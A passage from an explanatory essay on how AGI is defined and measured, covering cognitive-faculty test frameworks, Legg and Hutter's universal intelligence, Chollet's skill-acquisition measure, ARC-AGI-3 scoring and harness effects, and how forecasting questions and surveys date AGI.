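- metacognition, or knowledge and control of one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and suppressing an unhelpful impulse

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

To test an AI, examiners first give it a broad set of tasks for each faculty, using questions that its developers have not seen and that an independent party has checked. They then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large, demographically representative sample of adults who have completed secondary school. Finally, they calculate what percentage of those people the AI beats in each faculty and plot the ten results as a profile. Burnell and colleagues also want the results to include error margins, partly because an AI can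 give very different answers when it repeats the same task.

Kahn reads Burnell and colleagues as setting the bar for AGI at the human median in all ten faculties. Burnell and colleagues expect a system above all ten medians to do well in many real situations, but they do not call it AGI. They also hold that a system that lags behind people in even one faculty lacks the generality of human intelligence, so a high score in mathematics cannot make up for a low one in memory.

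Few people would be above the median in all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, about one person in 1,000 would be. If scores were normally distributed and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, about one in eleven would be. The method therefore has the same problem as Competent AGI in the earlier grid.

The two frameworks could give the same product very different scores for memory. Burnell and colleagues test the whole system, including its built-in tools, and accept any method of storing information that lets it keep track of that information over time. An assistant that writes notes to a file and reads them the next day could therefore do well. They recognise that allowing tools can undermine a test. If an AI looks up a historical date on the internet, the test measures its ability to search, so each test would need its own rule about tools.

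Burnell and colleagues separate learning (acquiring knowledge or skills) from memory (retaining them). An AI fails at learning if it recalls old facts but cannot update them, and at memory if it picks up a new fact and later loses it. In a footnote, they add that robust AI should be able to learn and retain new knowledge and skills over time, perhaps continuously. The skills they list under learning include those people acquire through practice, so the framework could in principle cover the robot's judgment of dry plants.

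Burnell and colleagues have so far published profiles of only three hypothetical systems, because good tests do not yet exist for several of the faculties, so there are no results to compare with 57%. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a $200,000 contest on the data-science site Kaggle to create tests for the five faculties with the largest gaps in testing: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. They planned to name the winners on 1 June 2026, but no profile of a real system seems to have followed.

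### Do human abilities fit machines?

Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory is based on correlations between cognitive abilities in people, and the same abilities need not be correlated in machines. An adult who does well at unfamiliar reasoning puzzles will probably also read and calculate well, so a psychologist can learn a lot from a short test. GPT-5, however, has full marks in mathematics and zero in memory storage, and neither score would have helped anyone predict the other.

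Hendrycks and colleagues accept this point. They write that reasoning tests predict people's results on other tests but may not do so for AI, and they give every ability the same weight because they do not know which matter most in machines. They also treat Raven's matrices as a measure of the ability to infer abstract rules, without assuming that a high score indicates high intelligence overall. This answers the worry about prediction well, because if an examiner tests all ten abilities directly, it doesn't matter whether one predicts another.

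Their reply does less to justify the choice of abilities, because the list also came from correlations in people's test scores. Factor analysis can detect an ability only if people differ in it. Nearly every adult can spend a year learning a new job without forgetting how to read, so the designers of human intelligence tests had no reason to test for that kind of forgetting. Neural networks can lose old abilities when they learn new ones, but the AGI Score has no item that would detect the loss.

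Some human tests also measure something different when a machine takes them. In the Stroop task, people name the colour of the ink in which a word appears, and they slow down if the word is the name of a different colour. Hendrycks and colleagues require a slowdown of less than 90 milliseconds as part of their test of quick naming. An AI that took exactly ten seconds over every word would meet this condition despite being slow, because its slowdown would be zero.

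The objection is more damaging to Fourati, who uses the correlations to argue that abilities depend on each other and that a severe weakness in one should lower the whole score. Even in people, a severe weakness in one ability does not always impair the others. Henry Molaison, an American patient who lost almost all ability to form new lasting memories after brain surgery in 1953, still scored above average on an intelligence test two years later, though he needed care for the rest of his life. His case supports counting memory as a separate requirement for independent living, but it does not justify lowering his score for reasoning.

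A better argument for including an ability is that real tasks require it. For example, managing a building project requires remembering what happened last week, but translating a page does not. Burnell and colleagues expect each of their ten faculties to matter for some kinds of real work, but say researchers still have to demonstrate the connection. Researchers could give a range of AI systems both the cognitive tests and several months of actual work, then check whether those with poor memory scores fail at jobs where memory should matter.

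## Definitions based on how efficiently a system learns

GPT-5 gets full marks for mathematics on the AGI Score, which doesn't account for how many worked problems OpenAI used to train it. A person might reach the same standard after a few thousand exercises. Some researchers think this difference in practice is central to intelligence, and define intelligence by how well, or how quickly, a system handles tasks that are new to it.

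### Universal intelligence

Three years before he co-founded DeepMind, Shane Legg proposed a definition of this kind with the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, reduced dozens of existing definitions to one idea, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and expressed it as a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, which is any person or program that chooses its next action based on what has happened so far, and μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins a dollar when it is right. It should always guess one if the coins are fair, but a good agent detects when they are biased and changes its guess.

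V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent π can expect in the environment μ, and the definition includes only environments where this total cannot exceed 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every extra bit, so simple environments count most. Σ adds up the weighted rewards over every such environment that a computer could simulate, and the result, Υ, is the agent's universal intelligence.

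Suppose there were only two environments. In the first, the agent earns a reward whenever it presses a different button from the one it pressed last, and the shortest program for this environment is 5 bits long. The second is chess, and its shortest program is 15 bits long. Real programs would be far longer. Deep Blue earns no reward in the first environment and the full reward of 1 in the second. A simple learning program, which keeps a table of the actions that have earned rewards, learns the button pattern soon enough to earn 0.6 but loses every game of chess.

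Υ(Deep Blue) = 2⁻⁵ × 0 + 2⁻¹⁵ × 1 ≈ 0.00003

Υ(learner) = 2⁻⁵ × 0.6 + 2⁻¹⁵ × 0 ≈ 0.019

The learner scores about 600 times as high. Legg and Hutter rank the real Deep Blue below a simple learner for the same reason: Deep Blue fails in countless environments with easy patterns.

Equal weights would not work, because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter justify favouring the simple ones with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. They note that intelligence tests also reward this preference. For example, the expected continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers and then gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this use of the razor. One reason for doubt is that preferring simple explanations does not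 make simple environments more important. Describing a hospital ward would take an enormous program, so an agent's success at nursing would hardly affect its score.

The length of a program also depends on the programming language. Legg and Hutter note that changing the language adds at most a fixed number of bits, which should be small for any reasonable language. But a few bits can reverse a ranking. In a language with a built-in command for chess, a chess program might be only 3 bits long, and Deep Blue would then score 0.125 and outrank the learner.

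Nobody can calculate Υ for a real agent, because there are infinitely many environments to try and no general method can compute K. Showing that a program for chess is the shortest requires checking that no shorter program does the same job. Some of the shorter programs may run for a very long time, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which programs will eventually stop. A search may therefore find shorter programs without ever confirming that it has found the shortest. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Veness tried to build a practical test that approximates Υ.

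Legg and Hutter replied that a definition need not be a test. Mathematicians have a precise definition of a random sequence, although nobody can check a sequence for every possible pattern. This is a fair defence of Υ as theory, but Υ doesn't help anyone decide when AI has become as intelligent as a person. Legg and Hutter did not know how people would score, but suggested that people might not do much better than some learning programs, because much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from the human senses.

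Υ also doesn't depend on where an ability came from. If a programmer wrote the rule "always switch buttons" into an agent, the agent would collect the full reward in the first environment and score higher than the learner without having learned anything.

### Chollet's measure

François Chollet, the creator of ARC-AGI, wanted a measure that would give little credit to such an agent. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argued that developers can give a system any level of skill by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited training data. Skill gained this way reveals little about how the system would handle a different task. A person who plays chess well must have learned it, and the same ability to learn would help with other subjects. Deep Blue's designers built in most of its chess knowledge, so its play is better evidence of their intelligence than of its own.

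Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill. In simplified form, the credit for reaching a given level of skill at a task is

credit = difficulty of generalisation / (prior knowledge + experience)

and a system's intelligence is its average credit over a range of tasks. The difficulty of generalisation is higher when the test situations differ more from those that the system has already met. It is zero for a program that has memorised all the answers. Suppose two programs reach the same standard at an unfamiliar card game. The difficulty is 10 units for both and each starts with 5 units of relevant knowledge, but one needs 5 units of experience and the other needs 995. The first gets a credit of 1 and the second gets 0.01. (Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, a later proposal, also emphasises the speed of learning.)

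The formula is hard to apply to a language model. Pretraining counts as prior knowledge if it helps with the task, and nobody can work out how much of several trillion tokens of training data helps. Chollet also expressed these quantities using the lengths of shortest programs, which raises the same problem as K. His practical solution was a benchmark of tasks on which extra knowledge should help little.

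### The first two ARC-AGI tests

ARC-AGI-1, which appeared with Chollet's paper, uses puzzles made of coloured grids. They require only what he calls core knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist and some basic geometry. Each task has its own rule, so memorising one answer does not help with the next. Language models did badly until late 2024, when OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, scored highly. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with rules that take more steps to work out. People need about 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 task and 300 seconds for an ARC-AGI-2 task. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the Anthropic model of that name had scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 by July 2026.

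ARC Prize, the foundation that Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop set up to run the tests, suspects that part of this progress comes from heavy training on similar tasks rather than more efficient learning. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a run in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the correct colour for each number in ARC's files, such as green for 3, although the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. The model had presumably been trained on plenty of ARC material. A developer can also have a model generate and solve puzzles in the same format, check the solutions automatically and train the model on the correct ones, repeating the process millions of times. Even a secret test task may then resemble something the model has been trained on.

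### Playing an ARC-AGI-3 game

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the single puzzles with 135 small video games. Of these, 25 are public, with 183 levels in total according to *Schema* (2026). Another 55 are semi-private, for testing models through their developers' servers, and the last 55 are fully private, for a competition. The private games are harder than the public ones, and most work differently.

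Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and a language model receives this grid as text. The player can use some or all of five keys, an undo command and a click on any cell. Nothing moves between turns, so reflexes do not matter. The games use no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and the designers also avoid conventions such as green for "go".

A game might show a small blue square, some grey walls and a striped shape in one corner. The model is told only that it is playing a game and should win. It presses a key and the square moves up. When it presses another, the square moves left and a row of yellow cells at the edge gets shorter, which may mean that moves are limited. When the square touches a white tile, the striped shape rotates. The model might guess that this shape has to match another one elsewhere in the grid, and plan a route that crosses the tile the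 right number of times. If the guess is correct, the level ends. The next level adds something new, such as a tile that changes the shape's colour, and the model has to combine this with what it learned in the first level.

The model therefore has to explore, work out how the game behaves and what the goal probably is, and carry out a plan. ARC Prize counts every action that affects the game, including those the player takes only to find out what a button does. It does not count reasoning or tool use. The action count measures experience, the second term in the denominator of Chollet's formula. It does not measure prior knowledge, so the test depends on the games being new to the model.

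### The scoring formula

For each level, ARC Prize compares the AI's number of actions, a, with a human baseline, h. In the technical report, the score for a level that the AI completes is

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

and an unfinished level scores zero. If the baseline is 10 actions and the AI takes 20, it gets 25%. If it takes 100, it gets 1%. The square is there to penalise systems that blunder through by trying everything. ARC Prize also stops the AI once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level.

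Later levels count for more. In a game with n levels, of which the AI completes the first k, the game score is

E = min[(1 + 2 + … + k) / (1 + 2 + … + n), (1·S₁ + 2·S₂ + … + n·Sₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n)]

and the total score is the average of E over all the games. Suppose an AI completes the first four of six levels, taking twice the baseline on the third and matching it on the other three. Its weighted sum is 1 + 2 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 = 7.75, and dividing by 21 gives 37%. The first fraction in the formula is a cap. Here it is 10/21, or 48%, and the AI could not exceed that however quickly it had finished those four levels.

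The printed formula for S allows a level score of 1.15², or about 132%, but the report gives the maximum as 115%. *VISTA* (2026) reports that the official scorer uses min(1.15, (h/a)²), which fits the stated maximum.

ARC Prize gave each game to ten members of the public and kept it if at least two of them finished it, so the claim that humans can solve 100% of the games doesn't mean that most people can solve each one. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, so those who got stuck don't affect the baseline. A typical person would score well below 100%, because they would leave some levels unfinished and take more actions than the median on others. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) uses ARC Prize's gameplay logs to estimate the average tester's score at 48% on the public games.

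### From 0.50% to 62.7%

At first, the best models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. In the April revision of the technical report, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score on the semi-private games, at 0.50%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported 0.25% for the same model in March, when the baseline was the second-best of ten human players instead of the median player. The easier baseline probably explains much of the difference.

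Scores then rose quickly. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, reported 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and thought scores would reach the benchmark's ceiling by the end of the year if the trend continued. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% on 24 July. ARC Prize reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7% on the Standard harness on 3 September.

Some of this rise could again come from training on similar tasks rather than from more efficient learning, because by then every developer knew the format. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a check on Opus 5 with Witness, a private collection of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 far less on these games than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before its first move, but did worse than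 Opus 4.8 where a game combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with training on similar games, though he can't tell from his test what data Anthropic used. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the broader concern that benchmarks of this family may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. A similar check on Astra, with unfamiliar games in a different format, would be good evidence of whether its score depends on such training.

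### What Astra could keep between moves

Also on 3 September, Astra scored 99.9% on the same semi-private games with a second harness, the Provider Adapter. The weights were the same, but the model had access to more of its own earlier work.

With the Standard harness, Astra can write notes in its visible reply and read them on later moves, but it loses the private reasoning it produced before replying. OpenAI complained about this in July, after looking into GPT-5.6 Sol's poor results. The official harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every action, and once the history passed 175,000 characters, it also dropped the oldest moves. The history showed that Sol had clicked a tile but not the plan behind the click, so Sol had to work out much of the game again after each action.

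The Provider Adapter relies on features that OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves the private reasoning from one move to the next, and when a conversation grows too long it uses compaction, which replaces the older part with a summary. OpenAI had found that the same two features raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. The effect on Astra was larger at every reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts:

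| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra did better with the Provider Adapter and reasoning effort set to "none" than with the Standard harness at maximum effort. ARC Prize does not report how much each feature contributed. If "none" means that the model does no private reasoning, the adapter would have none to preserve, so compaction or some other difference in how it handles the history would have to explain the gain at that setting. Oddly, "none" beats "low" with the Standard harness, possibly because a model with no private reasoning does more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps.

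News reports, including TNW's own launch coverage, often compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these results come from different harnesses. The like-for-like increase is from 7.8% to 62.7%. The earlier comparison between Sol and Opus 5 may also have been slightly unfair. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports a dispute over whether ARC Prize tested Sol through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's already had.

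In that dispute, Chollet ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but accepted general settings that are open to all of a developer's customers, provided that the tester reports them. ARC Prize had good reason to ban such harnesses. One from researchers at Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another, so its strategies evidently did not carry over. The features in the Provider Adapter are general, and they helped Astra across nearly the whole semi-private set.

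The Standard harness is better for comparing models, since all of them play under the same conditions. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. But the Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, because the human testers could remember why they had just pressed a button, even though they had no scratch pad.

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had wrongly expected that AI would still need many more actions than people even after it could finish the games. Astra still costs much more than people do. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its testers roughly $13 a game before bonuses.

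### Learning a game and keeping what was learned

On OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize praises how efficiently the model learns to solve new environments. "Learns" is a reasonable word here, because Astra starts with no information about what the buttons do and has a working description of the game by the later levels. Its notes from one game list the lengths of several mechanisms, the coordinates of the controls that change them, and a sequence of steps, such as extending one mechanism and then retracting another.

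All of this is in-context learning, which depends on the text and stored reasoning that the harness returns to the model. The 37-point gap between Astra's two best scores shows how much a fuller record of the current game helps. The scores don't test whether Astra would be any better at the same game a week later, because neither harness is meant to carry anything from one game to the next.

ARC-AGI-3 cannot test for such lasting improvement because it measures only a player's first attempt at each game. The median human attempt lasted 7.4 minutes, and nobody could try a game twice. A simple extension would be to have players repeat the same games the next day. People who remembered the rules should need fewer actions the second time, while a model that had retained nothing should need about as many as before. Whether experience with one game helps with a different one is a separate question.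 The people in the study may have had a small advantage from such experience, because they played about nine games in a session and could get used to the format.

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill that a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Like Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI", this definition does not specify how long a system must retain a skill, so a system that had to relearn its skills every day might satisfy it.

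### Why ARC Prize does not call Astra AGI

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, from April 2026, opens with the claim that "AGI is here when a system can learn like a human", and presents its data on people as proof that AGI had not yet arrived. By September, Astra had closed the gap with humans in those data, at least with the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize called this a major milestone but declined to call the model AGI.

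It gave two main reasons. First, it had said at the launch that a top score would not prove AGI. Second, the games are a narrow sample of what people can learn, because their rules never change, each has a fixed solution, and they all use the same small grid. Learning to run a shop or do research is much more open-ended, and often nobody can be sure what would count as success.

This is consistent with ARC Prize's definition, which covers any human skill. If ordinary people can learn these games quickly and an AI can't, the AI lacks something that people have, but success shows only one of the many kinds of skill that would need checking. The drawback is that no single test could establish AGI. The technical report describes the gap between AI and people as a moving target that needs new tests as AI improves, and ARC Prize is now considering how to evaluate open-ended innovation and self-improving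 AI. It has not said how many such tests a system would have to pass.

The strongest models now score close to 100% on the current games, which are therefore of little further use for testing them. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46% on 13 October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72% on 9 November, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% a day later, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100% on 17 November. ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses, so these scores are not necessarily improvements on Astra's 62.7%. Smaller models still do badly. Inkling 2 Small, which Thinking Machines released in November, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3.

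## How forecasting questions define AGI, and the dates they produce

ARC Prize can leave open how many tests a system must pass to count as AGI, but a forecasting question needs a rule for deciding whether the event has happened, because otherwise nobody can score the answers. Published median dates for AGI and similar milestones range from 2028 to 2098. Part of that spread reflects disagreement about how fast AI will improve, but much of it comes from differences between the rules.

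### Metaculus's two questions

Metaculus is a website that collects forecasts from volunteers and combines them. Its question *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* opened in January 2020 and required an AI system to pass four tests that a typical college-educated person could easily pass. Metaculus later renamed the event "weakly general AI". In August 2020, it opened *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which uses harder tests that only some humans need to be able to pass. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* is a betting market on a separate site that copies the harder tests.

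| Question | Test | Do current systems pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general | A Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, a chatbot award | Probably |
| Weakly general | At least 90% on Winograd problems, which require working out what a pronoun refers to | Probably |
| Weakly general | A 75th-percentile score on the SAT mathematics exam from images of the pages, after training on fewer than ten SAT exams | The score, yes; outsiders cannot check the training limit |
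| Weakly general | Learning the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and exploring all 24 rooms in under 100 hours of play | No known demonstration |
| General | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try hard to expose the machine | No known demonstration |
| General | Assembling a complex model car from written instructions, using a robot | No known demonstration |
| General | At least 75% in every subject of MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and 90% on average | The average, yes; every subject, uncertain |
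| General | Correct programs for 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a coding benchmark, at the first attempt | Probably, but developers rarely report it |

A single system must pass all four tests in a question. It must also be integrated enough to explain its SAT answers, for example, so a developer cannot just combine four specialised programs.

Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports a February 2026 tally by Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about AI. He credited GPT-4.5 with passing the weaker question's Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd problems and GPT-4 with the SAT, which left only the Atari game. His tally was generous because it combined three different models, and GPT-3's best published score on Winogrande, the version specified in the question, was about 78%. Newer models would probably pass all three tests, but developers do not publish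 their training data, so outsiders cannot check how many SAT exams it contains.

*Montezuma's Revenge* is hard to learn because the player earns points only after long sequences of correct moves, so a program that presses buttons at random gets almost no feedback. Go-Explore, which researchers at Uber built in 2018, got through the first level but needed billions of frames of play, while 100 hours of play at 60 frames per second is only 21.6 million frames. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that a current model might work out the rules quickly, but the games in that test don't move until the player does, so they don't test the well-timed jumps that *Montezuma's Revenge* requires.

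The weaker question's median has moved later while AI has improved. It was 19 April 2027 in an August 2025 copy of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), and 23 August 2028 in the site's list of questions on 26 July 2026. The date now depends largely on when somebody runs a strong model on a 1984 video game and announces the result, and there is little commercial reason to do so. The later median therefore probably doesn't mean that forecasters became more pessimistic about AI. This obstacle was also hard to foresee. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, a 2023 post, argued that the Turing test was the hardest of the question's four requirements because it was the only one with an opponent.

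Over the same period, the harder question's median moved only three months, from July 2032 to October 2032. Its robot test is a real obstacle, but its MMLU test may be hard partly because the benchmark contains errors. Aryo Gema and colleagues checked a sample of MMLU's virology questions in 2024 and found errors in 57% of them. A system that knew virology perfectly could therefore score below the required 75% because the answer key is wrong.

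### Three rules based on work

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit organisation, regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) and members of the public. Its article *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, measured against human performance in 2025, and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. This definition is much more specific than the one in OpenAI's Charter, and the 2025 baseline keeps the standard from rising as people get better tools. A footnote to the same article instead describes the event as beating "the top human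 performance" on the vast majority of such tasks, which is harder to achieve.

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. News reports often omit this condition. The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. It reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%, which is halfway between the values for 2050 and 2065. The unconditional median is therefore around 2057, an approximation because it combines medians from separate answers.

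AI Impacts, a research group, surveys researchers who publish in leading machine learning conferences and journals. Its main milestone is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than human workers. The median date was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). In the latest survey, published in September 2026, it was 2042.

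The researchers answered that survey in December 2024, so their answers don't reflect anything that happened in 2025 or 2026. AI Impacts invited 19,874 people and analysed 1,580 responses. AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the venues it sampled.

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, uses a narrower milestone, the automated coder. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as an AI so useful that a company developing AGI would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. By April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for this milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's had moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

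The group's August 2026 update moved the dates slightly earlier and added a simple way to calculate them. Let u be the coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. AI Futures Project assumes that u − 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo puts u at 2 now, expects u − 1 to double every five months, and thinks an automated coder corresponds to u = 20. The time left is then

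5 × log₂((20 − 1)/(2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

which gives about May 2028. The result depends heavily on a number that is hard to measure. Kokotajlo regards an uplift of 1.04, from a METR study, as roughly the lowest plausible value, and starting there would add almost two years. (METR is a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems.) The group also used METR's measurements of task length and AI companies' revenue, and got similar dates from all three methods. Kokotajlo takes some confidence from this agreement, though the same people chose the inputs to each.

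| Event | Who answered, and when | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus: weakly general AI | About 1,800 volunteers, July 2026 | August 2028 |
| Metaculus: first general AI | About 1,900 volunteers, July 2026 | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute: panel majority agrees AGI exists | Experts, April–May 2026 | 2050, if by 2100 |
| The same | Superforecasters, April–May 2026 | 2047, if by 2100 |
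| AI Impacts: HLMI | Published researchers, December 2024 | 2042 |
| AI Impacts: all occupations automatable | Published researchers, December 2024 | 2098 |
| AI Futures Project: automated coder | Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Mid-2028 |
| The same | Lifland, April 2026 | Mid-2030 |

### Different events and different beliefs

The same forecasters can give very different dates depending on which event they are asked about. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when an AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours, with an 80% success rate. The experts' median was 2030, twenty years before their median for AGI. They evidently think that completing long programming tasks is only a small part of what an AI must do to match professionals in every office job.

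On the same programming question, the superforecasters' median was 2028 and the public's was 2037. Both groups were forecasting the same event, so the nine-year gap reflects different beliefs about progress. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in expert forecasts came from disagreement between experts. The rest came from each expert's own uncertainty, so even a single expert who gives a median such as 2050 considers a wide range of dates plausible.

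The narrower event explains only part of the gap between the AI Futures Project's 2028 and the Institute's 2050. The Project also forecasts "top-expert-dominating AI", which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and so demands at least as much ability as the Institute's definition. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster in the August update, gives an automated coder a 60% chance by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. He thinks a gap of more than five years between that and top-expert-dominating AI is quite unlikely once AI starts speeding up hardware research. His answers imply that top-expert-dominating AI will probably arrive by 2040, while the Institute's median expert gives AGI only about a 20% chance by 2039, a difference due mostly to the forecasters' beliefs rather than their definitions.

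Forecasters disagree about how well success on benchmarks carries over to ordinary work. In November 2026, Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks than forecasts based on METR's measurements predict. The Institute's experts may instead have underestimated progress. In spring 2026, their median forecast for the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year was 3.4 hours. METR reported 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview before the survey closed.

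Neither explanation accounts for the gap between AI Impacts' two dates. In the same survey, the median date was 2042 for machines being able to do every task and 2098 for all occupations becoming fully automatable. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, and the second date should be no later than the first. AI Impacts does not know why the gap is so large, but suggests that the different definitions and question formats contribute. Respondents may picture software when they read "task" and nurses or judges when they read "occupation". The gap has narrowed from about a century in 2022 to 69 years in 2023 and 56 in 2024, but it is still much larger than the spread of the other medians in the table, which run from 2028 to 2050. A median from either question alone is weak evidence about when human-level AI will arrive.

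Changes in wording also make it harder to compare forecasts over time. A 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues altered the definition of HLMI, and AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) warns that this limits comparison with its own results. The AI Futures Project previously forecast a "superhuman coder", a somewhat stronger milestone than the automated coder. In August 2026, it clarified that its dates assume AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, which only some of its forecasters had assumed before. A government limit on training could therefore delay the milestone by years without showing that the forecast was wrong.

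Forecasters can also change their minds about what an event requires. In April 2026, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the task length an automated coder would need to handle from three years of human work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the length that AI can handle doubles every four months, this change alone brings his date forward by about six months.

Two newer sources give earlier dates but do not replace the medians in the table. The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers in October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% answered that AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% expected it in three to five years. The median answer falls between 2029 and 2031. The survey defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks as well as a well-trained person,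 which is a looser requirement than "every task", and its small sample may also have been more optimistic. The AI Futures Project updated its forecasts again in November. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives less than a 50% chance that an AI able to fully automate AI research will exist in 2027. He says he disagrees with the Project on this, which implies that the Project considers it more likely than not.

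### Learning after deployment, and "yes" on a technicality

None of these rules explicitly requires a system to keep learning after release. The Atari test comes closest, because the system has to learn the game from limited play. But the developer could provide that play during training, or the system could keep notes in its context window and lose them afterwards. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* raises the same problem with the harder Metaculus question, since a model that cannot develop new capabilities for itself might still pass. Its few traders gave a 76% chance that the question's author would not consider the winning system AGI.

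The rules based on work could indirectly require lasting learning. If a lawyer's assistant has to remember each client's preferences, a system that cannot might fail that task. Under the Forecasting Research Institute's rule, however, it could fail up to 10% of the tasks in every occupation and still qualify. An automated coder might not need lasting learning either, if written notes and frequent new versions of the model were good enough for the company using it. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, by contrast, makes on-the-job learning central to his forecast.

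The Institute has asked about these abilities separately. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), experts forecast what share of the panel would consider various weaknesses serious at the end of 2030. The median forecast was 20% for long-term memory but 55% for metacognition. Many panelists who discussed metacognition and continual learning called them the main unsolved limitation. These experts evidently expected AI to get better at storing facts well before it could guide its own learning.

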